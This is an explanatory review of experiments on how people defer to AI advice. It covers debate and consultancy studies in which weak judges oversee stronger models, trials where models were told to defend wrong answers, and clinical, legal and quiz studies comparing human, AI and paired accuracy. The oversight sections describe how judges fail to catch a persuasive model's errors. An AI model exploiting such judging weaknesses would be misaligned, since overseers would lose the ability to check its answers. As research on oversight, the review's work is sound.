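Models asked directly about these claims were far more accurate than people who read a debate. Claude Sonnet 4, which is weaker than the model that argued in the debates, was right 85.3% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time. Someone who copied Sonnet's answers would have been nearly 28 points more accurate than the people who read a debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%, still about 20 points below Sonnet's.

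### A consultant that is wrong half the time

In all four experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant's side so that it defended the wrong answer about half the time. This is a sensible way to study how people respond to mistakes, because it gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds and produces enough wrong advice to measure how often people recognize it as wrong. Michael and colleagues meant this setup as a worst case, and acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half the time.

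But beating this kind of consultancy does not show that a judge can beat a model that is usually right and picks its own side. The assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to it scores only 50%. A judge who rejects equal shares of the right and wrong advice does no worse than that, but would do worse than always deferring if the model were usually right.

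Rahman and colleagues report that people ended up right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant defended the right answer, and in about 37% of those in which it defended the wrong one. The table estimates how often people would be right if the consultant became more reliable and those rates stayed the same. The debate column does not change, because someone argues for each answer whichever one the model prefers.

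| How often the consultant is right | Always deferring | Person with consultant | Person after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

When the consultant is right 90% of the time, people are more accurate with consultancy than with debate, and copying the consultant is more accurate than either. At about 70%, the order reverses, even though the people and the arguments are the same.

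I wouldn't expect the rates to stay exactly the same.

People who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably defer to it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A model's real mistakes may also be harder to spot than a falsehood it has been told to defend. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). If it had been right 90% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, they would have scored about 75%, 15 points less than if they had copied its answers.

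### When the model picks its own side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary use by studying open consultancy and open debate. The judges were models, most of them weaker than the model that argued, so the results may not carry over to people. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about nine sets of two-option questions. Its preferred answer was right on 88% of questions about a text that only it could read, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

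In open consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge like this can't improve on a model that is usually right. If a model is 84% accurate and the judge rejects 10% of its answers regardless of whether they are correct, the judge loses 8.4 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting correct answers and gains 1.6 by rejecting wrong ones.

Open debate made judges much better at recognizing when the model had picked the wrong answer, but somewhat worse at recognizing when it had picked the right one. If the model is right on 84% of questions, a loss of one percentage point in judges' accuracy on those questions cancels a gain of 5.25 points on the questions it gets wrong.

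Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on questions about a hidden text. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still see promise in debate because they want judges to help train models, and a judge who approves a model's mistakes could reinforce them. Catching errors may be worth some loss of accuracy elsewhere when training a model, but it is less worthwhile for someone who only wants the right answer to a question.

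The comparison may understate how well open consultancy would do. Kenton and colleagues took its results from existing sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's own. The judges could not tell that the model was arguing for its own answer, so they had less reason to defer to it than a user who asks a model for its answer.

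## Experiments with wrong advice and with pay for accuracy

People who copy a right answer from a model get the same score whether they checked it carefully or barely read it. Some researchers therefore arrange for the advice to be wrong, either by choosing questions the model can't answer correctly or by telling it to give a wrong answer. They then compare people who can see the advice with people who can't. If those who see it are less accurate, the advice must have led people to abandon right answers, and the quality of the source can't explain why they followed it.

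### Giving up on "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, usually made up an answer. In each of the five experiments, only some people had access to the model's advice, but everyone could decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Most experiments on deference require an answer to every question, so they can't show whether advice changes people's willingness to answer.

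In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers switched to stored replies for the other experiments. In the second experiment, the share of questions people declined fell from 44% to 3%.

The last three experiments also measured accuracy. When people were not paid for right answers, they answered 27.5% of all questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one of these experiments, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 30 without the AI, close to their accuracy of 28%. With the AI it was 76, although they were right only 10% of the time.

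Replacing "I don't know" and wrong guesses with the advice could not have lowered accuracy, so the 18-point drop means that people gave up at least two-thirds of the right answers they would have given on their own.

The pair was about as accurate as the model alone. The last three experiments used three stored replies per question, 18 in all, of which one or two were correct under the published answer key. One reply gives the turtle's color as green, which matches the key. Another describes a football team's uniform as white with blue trim, which might also count because the key lists "white". Someone who copied every reply would score between 6% and 11%, and participants who weren't paid for accuracy averaged between 7% and 11%.

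Having to ask for the advice made little difference. People could request it in the fourth experiment, and it appeared beside every question in the fifth. Without pay, people who had to ask declined 2% of questions and had an accuracy of 11%, compared with 1% and 7% for those who did not have to ask. Those who had to ask did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so nearly everyone saw nearly all the advice in both experiments.

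The disappearance of "I don't know" could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know this, and nobody told them afterwards whether an answer was right. Those who weren't paid for accuracy also lost nothing by answering wrongly, so it was reasonable for them to submit any answer that had some chance of being right.

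People also had some reason to expect an AI to know about films. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. People who copied one of those models would probably have been more accurate than people with no AI.

### Right and wrong advice on the same puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave the same people both right and wrong advice on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

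Participants with access to GPT-4o could chat with it as much as they liked before typing an answer. Hidden instructions made it give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures include the puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people without it.

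Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, the 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have said 10 cents on their own counts as having followed the AI. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. With wrong advice, people solved nearly a third fewer puzzles than they would have without it. Neither figure measures how much people scrutinised the advice.

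In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had less than a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they consulted it, they were not reliably more likely to reject its answer. People who trusted AI more had more than three times the odds of following a wrong answer.

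The link with trust is hard to interpret because people rated their trust after doing the puzzles, and those who had followed the chatbot may have reported more trust because they had followed it. In all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, whether the AI was right had a larger effect on the accuracy of people who trusted it more, so they would also gain more from an AI that rarely made mistakes.

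### Pay, feedback and a model's track record

Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, in which a reminder of the rule appeared with every question.

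| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| No AI, pay | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI on request, no pay | 11% | 88% | 2% |
| AI on request, pay | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Pay improved the results of people who had the AI, but they still did much worse than people without it. Under the payment rule, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without the AI lost about half a cent. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

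Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that pay would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when they had access to the AI. Pay raised the share of declined questions by 6 points with the AI and 9 points without it, which did not clearly support the prediction. In an earlier experiment in which the payment was explained only once, pay had no detectable effect on how often people declined.

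Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from people asking the AI less often, because pay reduced the average number of requests from 5.3 to 4.5. People must also have overridden advice they had seen, since pay raised accuracy from 7% to 14% in the experiment that displayed the advice automatically. Pay did not improve accuracy without the AI in either experiment, which suggests that it made people readier to use what they already knew.

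This may explain why paying for accuracy has had little effect in other experiments. Participants in the web-research experiment had little knowledge of their own to rely on, and a bonus for right answers had no visible benefit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy neither raised human raters' overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on AI assistance.

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined pay with feedback. In their third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

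Pay and feedback raised accuracy from 49.6% to 63.3% when people had the AI, and from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle that each person attempted without it. People given both pay and feedback therefore gained nothing on average from the AI, which was right half the time.

Since everyone who received pay also received feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without pay for accuracy. In its third experiment, students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with the others. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the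 student had been especially sure of, with an average confidence of 95%.

| Share who gave up their right answer on the fifth question | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Assistant had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's past accuracy made no reliable difference to whether students followed its advice. With feedback, students learned to ignore an assistant that had always been wrong, but when an assistant that had always been right made its first mistake, two-thirds of the students using it abandoned a right answer to follow its advice. Students had learned how often to trust the assistant overall, which did not help them recognise that mistake.

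Deferring to a model that is nearly always right may benefit people overall, because they gain on most questions and lose only on the rare errors. But ordinary users seldom get feedback this quickly. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear and depend on many other things.

### Paying people to work without the AI

Ordinary pay for right answers can even encourage over-reliance, because accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's answer and must either accept it or solve the problem alone. Let *P*ₐ be the chance that the AI is right and *P*ₕ the chance that the person would be right. A right final answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. The expected payoffs are

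accepting: *P*ₐγ − (1 − *P*ₐ)β

solving: *P*ₕγ − (1 − *P*ₕ)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person would give up 0.6 pence to avoid the effort. The last term is then 0.6/6 = 0.10. Someone who would be right 80% of the time does best by accepting the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. This calculation assumes the person knows both probabilities, so they are not misjudging the AI.

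Larger rewards or penalties shrink this gap. Holstein and colleagues propose instead to pay a bonus, θ, for each right answer the person works out alone. The condition for accepting becomes

*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ + (θ*P*ₕ − λ)/(γ + β)

The bias disappears when θ = λ/*P*ₕ, which is 0.75 pence in this example. A larger bonus pushes people towards working alone even when the AI is more accurate.

Whether the bias needs correcting depends on the value of the person's time. An organisation that cares only about accuracy should want people to solve the problem themselves whenever they are more accurate than the AI. One that also pays for their time might prefer them to accept a slightly worse answer from the AI to save time.

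Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and everyone saw its answer and a rough indication of its confidence. The participants were in three groups of 60, each with a different pay scheme but the same maximum payout.

| Pay for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
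|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any photograph alone | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving alone when the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses made people accept far fewer answers outright but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report both accuracy differences as highly significant, but they put the gain from the targeted bonus at 0.09 standard deviations. A difference that small between two groups of 60 would normally not be significant (p of about 0.6). Their test weights each participant by the precision of that person's results and apparently treats those weights as extra observations.

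The targeted bonus seemed to help most on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. With groups of this size, even this difference would not be clear evidence that the bonus helped. People who received the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. They got about 15 answers right each, compared with 16 under ordinary pay, based on multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed.

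Another problem with the bonus for solving any photograph alone was that people could claim it without doing the work. They chose to solve a photograph and then submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some of these cases were probably honest agreement, but participants also said they did this to collect the bonus. The fall in acceptance from 51% to 13% therefore overstates how much less they relied on the AI.

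### What makes people more or less likely to adopt an answer

The comparisons below come from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who used science and logic questions, and by Shaw and Nave, who used puzzles. The rates cannot be compared between rows because the questions and the mix of right and wrong advice differ.

| Condition | Adoption with it | Adoption without it | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
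| The person is unsure of their own answer | 84% | 42% | Science and logic |
| The AI argues its case instead of just stating an answer | 42% | 17% | Science and logic |
| The adviser is an AI instead of a person | 83% | 50% | Science and logic |
| The person gets pay and feedback | 58% | 80% | Puzzles, wrong advice only |
| The person has 30 seconds per puzzle | 72% | 75% | Puzzles, wrong advice only |

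People's confidence in their own answers matters partly because it often reflects how much they know. In the first two of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the assistant persuaded unsure students about equally often whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When students were sure of their first answer, it persuaded them in 84% of first conversations if it argued for the right answer and 57% if it argued for the wrong one. People can apparently use a conversation to test an answer only if they have some relevant knowledge.

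Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. Their experiments don't test this, because all the advice was fluent. The comparison between an argued case and a bare answer comes closer, but the two also differ in how much information they give and whether people can ask questions. Length may matter too, since the AI's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers it was compared with.

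The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to increase reliance on the AI. It did make rejecting the advice less useful, because people who overrode a wrong answer under time pressure were more likely to give another wrong answer than the right one.

It is also unclear whether the option to abstain reduces deference. Marcoccia and colleagues gave everyone this option, so they could measure how the AI affected how often people abstained, but not how people would have behaved without the option. People with access to the AI abstained so rarely that the option probably prevented few mistakes. It might work better if people knew how often the model was wrong.

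### The same behaviour with a more accurate model

Advice in the film experiments was nearly always wrong, so someone who rejected every answer would look like an excellent judge. The same person would do badly with a model that was right 95% of the time. These experiments measure how susceptible people are to wrong advice, but whether people should defer also depends on how often the advice is right.

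Shaw and Nave report people's accuracy both when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. If we hold those two rates fixed, we can project the results to a more accurate AI, as with the consultancy results. The last column of the table gives the AI accuracy at which the pair no longer meets the break-even condition and copying every answer becomes more accurate.

| | Pair's accuracy when the AI is right | Pair's accuracy when the AI is wrong | Pair's accuracy with a 90% accurate AI | Copying is better above |
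|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71.0% | 31.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 68.5% | 30.7% | 65% | 49% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 81.0% | 45.5% | 77% | 71% |

If the AI were 90% accurate, people who behaved as they did in the first experiment would score 67%, while people who copied its every answer (complete "surrender") would score 90%. The first group would fall short mainly by using the AI too little, since they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. Pay and feedback would raise their accuracy considerably but still leave them 13 points behind those who copied every answer.

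These rates would probably change, as with the consultants. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people who got feedback would learn to defer more to a better model, and people might find its own mistakes less convincing than the wrong answers GPT-4o had been told to give.

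## Realistic tasks with expert players, physicians, patients and reviewers

Most of the experiments so far gave people unfamiliar questions, and in several, researchers chose when the advice would be wrong. Quiz players, physicians and legal reviewers know more about their tasks, and researchers have let them work with an AI system's actual answers. These experts should catch more of the system's mistakes, but they may also be more likely to dismiss its correct answers.

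### Quiz teams and their AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. In its two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Entrants in a separate competition had built 16 AI agents from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each team chose two agents per match. Players knew the agents only by nickname, so they had to judge each agent by how it had played.

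The matches involved two kinds of deference. On "tossup" questions, a moderator read clues from hard to easy, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and could no longer answer that question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the match, but if they left it active, they had to accept its answers unseen. On "bonus" questions, the players agreed on a first guess, read each agent's answer with its explanation and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer.

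Agents were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions and players in 20.0%. One agent was 90% confident that a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat was Willy Wonka. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team asked to mute it immediately. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active, and that these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. They usually muted an agent only after it had lost them points. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if the agent had stayed silent.

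The bonus questions allow a direct comparison with the AI.

| Answer to bonus questions | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players' first guess | 42.6% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.5% |
| Players' first guess or at least one agent | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

The teams did slightly better than oracle selection, because their discussions sometimes produced a right answer that nobody had given at first. They also beat a randomly picked agent by 22 points.

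Much of that lead came from having two agents. The figures imply that exactly one agent was right on 36.6% of the questions, so someone who always chose the better answer would have gained 18.3 points over a single agent. Both agents were wrong and the players' first guess was right on only 3.0% of questions, so the players contributed more by working out which agent to believe than by supplying answers. When they did not know the answer and only one agent was right, they picked that agent 83.3% of the time.

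Comparing the teams with the best agent alone would shrink the lead further. The agents' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%, so the best agent may have been about as accurate as the teams. Most teams could not have used that agent, because only one team could draft each agent in a given round. But an organisation that could use the best agent for every question might have gained little by adding the players.

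The questions also favoured collaboration, because Gor and colleagues had trivia experts write them so that players and AI systems would make up for each other's weaknesses. Players tend to struggle with precise factual recall, while AI systems tend to struggle with indirect references and culture-dependent reasoning. Ordinary work may offer people and AI systems fewer chances to correct each other.

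### Confidence and agreement as guides

When the agents' answers conflicted, choosing by stated confidence gave the right answer 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Different people had built the agents, so a confidence rating of 90% could mean different things from different agents.

Players seldom relied on these ratings. When they revised a guess, 54.8% of the time they did so because the agents agreed with each other, and those revisions were always right. They based another 35.0% of revisions on their own knowledge, and 92.4% of those were right.

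Teams seldom missed an agent's right answer overall, but they failed to adopt it 60.7% of the time when the other agent agreed with their wrong first guess. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, the players had two votes against one in these cases, and agreement is usually evidence that an answer is right. The 60.7% includes only cases in which the majority was wrong, so we can't conclude from it that siding with the majority was a bad policy. Siding with the majority would be a mistake if players and agents tended to make the same errors and the players counted the agent's vote as independent evidence, which is called correlation neglect.

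Players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or used words from the question. A better sign of a right answer was an explanation that a language model rated as showing a grasp of the question. Answers whose explanations cited specific clues were more likely to be right, and players were also more likely to choose them.

### Physicians with access to the model

Physicians have generally gained less. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

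This result has at least two possible explanations. The researchers developed their prompt over several attempts and entered each case in full, while the physicians wrote their own prompts without training, so the physicians may have received worse answers. Or they may have received good answers and dismissed them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that Goh and colleagues tested neither explanation.

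Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the cases and the scoring, but had seventy physicians paste each case into a customised version of GPT-4 so that the model had the facts. Some physicians consulted it from the start. Others answered first, then pasted in their answers, and GPT-4 compared its own diagnoses with theirs. The second group scored 75% before consulting GPT-4 and 82% afterwards, while those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. GPT-4 alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly better than either group.

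This suggests that poor prompting caused much of the earlier shortfall, though the comparison is between two studies, and the physicians in the later one had more experience with chatbots. The lack of a significant difference from GPT-4 alone is also weak evidence that they performed equally, because the researchers graded only 30 of its answers.

Even with complete information, the pair can be less accurate than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, to list up to three diagnoses for each complex case. One group saw suggestions that GPT-5 had prepared in advance, so nobody had to write a prompt. Clinicians listed the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of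 the time.

Clinicians in the AI group also recorded a first answer, which makes it possible to count how often they failed to adopt a correct suggestion. In 178 responses, the first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and clinicians corrected only 85 of them (47.8%). Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 93 missed corrections make up about a third of the group's roughly 270 responses, which is more than enough to explain a shortfall of 20 points.

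### Students who beat ChatGPT on one case

In one medical trial, students using ChatGPT were more accurate than ChatGPT alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 students three cases of diseases that affect the joints and immune system. Half the students used ordinary resources and named the right diagnosis 32.4% of the time. The other half started the same way, then entered the full case into ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) with a standard prompt, and could ask follow-up questions. Their final diagnoses were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for ChatGPT's first suggestion.

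Thirty-four students made 102 diagnoses with ChatGPT, which was right on 73 and wrong on 29. The students got 8 of those 73 wrong but corrected 14 of the 29, so they made six more correct diagnoses than ChatGPT alone.

According to the published percentages, 28 of the 29 errors occurred on the same case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood.

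| Right diagnoses | Students before ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Students after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis case | 25 of 34 | 6 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| Other two cases | not used here | 67 of 68 | 61 of 68 |

The students beat ChatGPT on the arthritis case because most of them already knew the answer, and consulting ChatGPT made them less accurate. On the other two cases, they did worse than ChatGPT. With only three cases, the overall result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. If the researchers had replaced the arthritis case with another that ChatGPT nearly always got right, the students using ChatGPT would probably have been less accurate overall than ChatGPT alone.

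Questioning the model helped some students. Two who had correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile form of the disease, then kept their diagnosis.

### When the user must supply the facts

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no case summary to paste in. To study this situation, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of symptoms and everyday details. Participants decided what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a health website.

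Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, on average. People using the same models scored below 34.5% on naming conditions and below 44.2% on choosing care. They did no better than the comparison group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts help explain why people using the models were less accurate than the models alone. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out needed information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Inconsistent answers from the models also contributed. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

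People lost even more accuracy after the right condition had appeared in the conversation. On average, it appeared in about 69% of conversations but under 34.5% of final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so people were not simply refusing to defer. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

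The scoring rule made this second loss larger. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. A person who copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, but people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models tested alone could also benefit from this rule by naming several conditions, so the 94.9% does not mean they would have given a correct single diagnosis that often.

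Relaying facts through a conversation seems to be difficult even for a language model. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which had the full description and played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did but far less often than the models that received the description directly.

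In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' final answers included the right diagnosis in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% of those with it. The accuracy of doctors with the assistant did not differ significantly from that of the assistant's own suggestions, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

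The assistant's performance in this comparison also depends partly on the doctors' skill, because the assistant had only the information that their questions drew out. An AI system working alone would have to interview the patient itself.

The assistant's leading suggestions were wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see them, and the doctors gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of these (57%). Doctors who could not see the suggestions made the same errors in 19 of the 47 consultations where the suggestions were wrong (40%), so many of the matching errors probably had nothing to do with deference. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

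Trials with real patients rarely allow a comparison with the model alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and in 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. Clinicians made the decisions in both groups, so the trial measured only whether the model helped them.

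### Reviewing default judgments

Legal review differs from diagnosis because the evidence is already in the file. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side did not respond. In debt cases, a reviewer must check whether the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements, and nobody appears on the debtor's behalf to point out mistakes.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-4.1 assistant for this work. For each requirement, it recommends a decision and cites passages that the reviewer can open in the original documents. They trained 66 law students in the task and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

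Averaged over the study's seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The pair was more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points each, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that the lead was statistically significant. Overall, the pair made about 14 more correct decisions out of 1,428 than the assistant alone.

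Accuracy is a poor measure of success here because defects were rare. Only 89 of the 1,428 decisions involved a requirement that the case failed to meet, so someone who approved everything would have been right 93.8% of the time, about as often as the students who used the assistant.

The number of defects caught is more informative. In 18 reviews, the creditor's request for judgment went beyond what its original complaint had sought. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these and students without it caught 11. This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but the published comparison with the assistant alone covers accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the students caught defects the assistant would have missed.

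The citations probably helped by making answers easier to check than to produce. Time savings were generally largest on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. Students using the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. Court staff might respond differently because they have more experience and spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten.

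### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the studies that report a figure for each of the three conditions. The diagnosis scores from Goh and colleagues and from Everett and colleagues are points on a grading scale, and the other figures are shares of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person or team with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 42.6% | 59.2% | 81.4% | Gor and colleagues |
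| Rheumatology cases | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% | Roemer and colleagues |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | Bentegeac and colleagues |
| General diagnosis, physicians' own prompts | 74% | 92% | 76% | Goh and colleagues |
| General diagnosis, full case entered | 75% | 87% | 82–85% | Everett and colleagues |
| Default judgments | 88% | 93% | 94% | Worledge and colleagues |

The two largest leads over the AI came where it got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, which left people many errors to correct. But the AI's accuracy can't fully explain the results, because it was similar on the rheumatology and kidney cases, yet the students scored six points higher than the AI and the clinicians 20 points lower.

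Part of that difference is that the students adopted answers they had not thought of more readily than the kidney clinicians did. None of the students in the comparison group diagnosed the first rheumatology case, but 85% of those with ChatGPT did. The clinicians rejected about half of the correct suggestions that contradicted them. Specialists may be more attached to their first answers than students are, but it may also matter that only the students could question the model.

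In both successes, it helped that people knew things the model did not. The students knew that a 20-year-old could have rheumatoid arthritis, and the quiz players knew enough to tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not have answered the question themselves. With a newer model that did not confuse the two forms of arthritis, the students would have had almost nothing to correct.

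**Repeated feedback** may have helped the quiz teams, who watched their agents succeed and fail over several rounds. Their error rate on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18%, and they became much better at choosing between agents that disagreed. However, the rounds had different themes and the last were knockout matches, so easier questions or stronger teams could explain some of the improvement. The students beat ChatGPT without receiving any feedback, so feedback can't be necessary for beating a model. Pooled analyses of many studies offer a broader test.

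People recorded a first guess both in the studies that succeeded, with quiz players and students, and in the one that failed with kidney clinicians. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to answer before or after seeing the model's diagnosis and found no significant difference in overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

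A user's first guess can also influence the model. When physicians pasted their answers in with the case, all three of their diagnoses appeared on GPT-4's list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had not seen them. This happened even though GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently first. Users who want a second opinion would do better to keep their own answer out of the prompt.

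Expecting AI help may make people's first answers worse. The kidney clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestions, compared with 37.2% for those who never received any. The groups might have differed by chance, but the AI group may also have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise.

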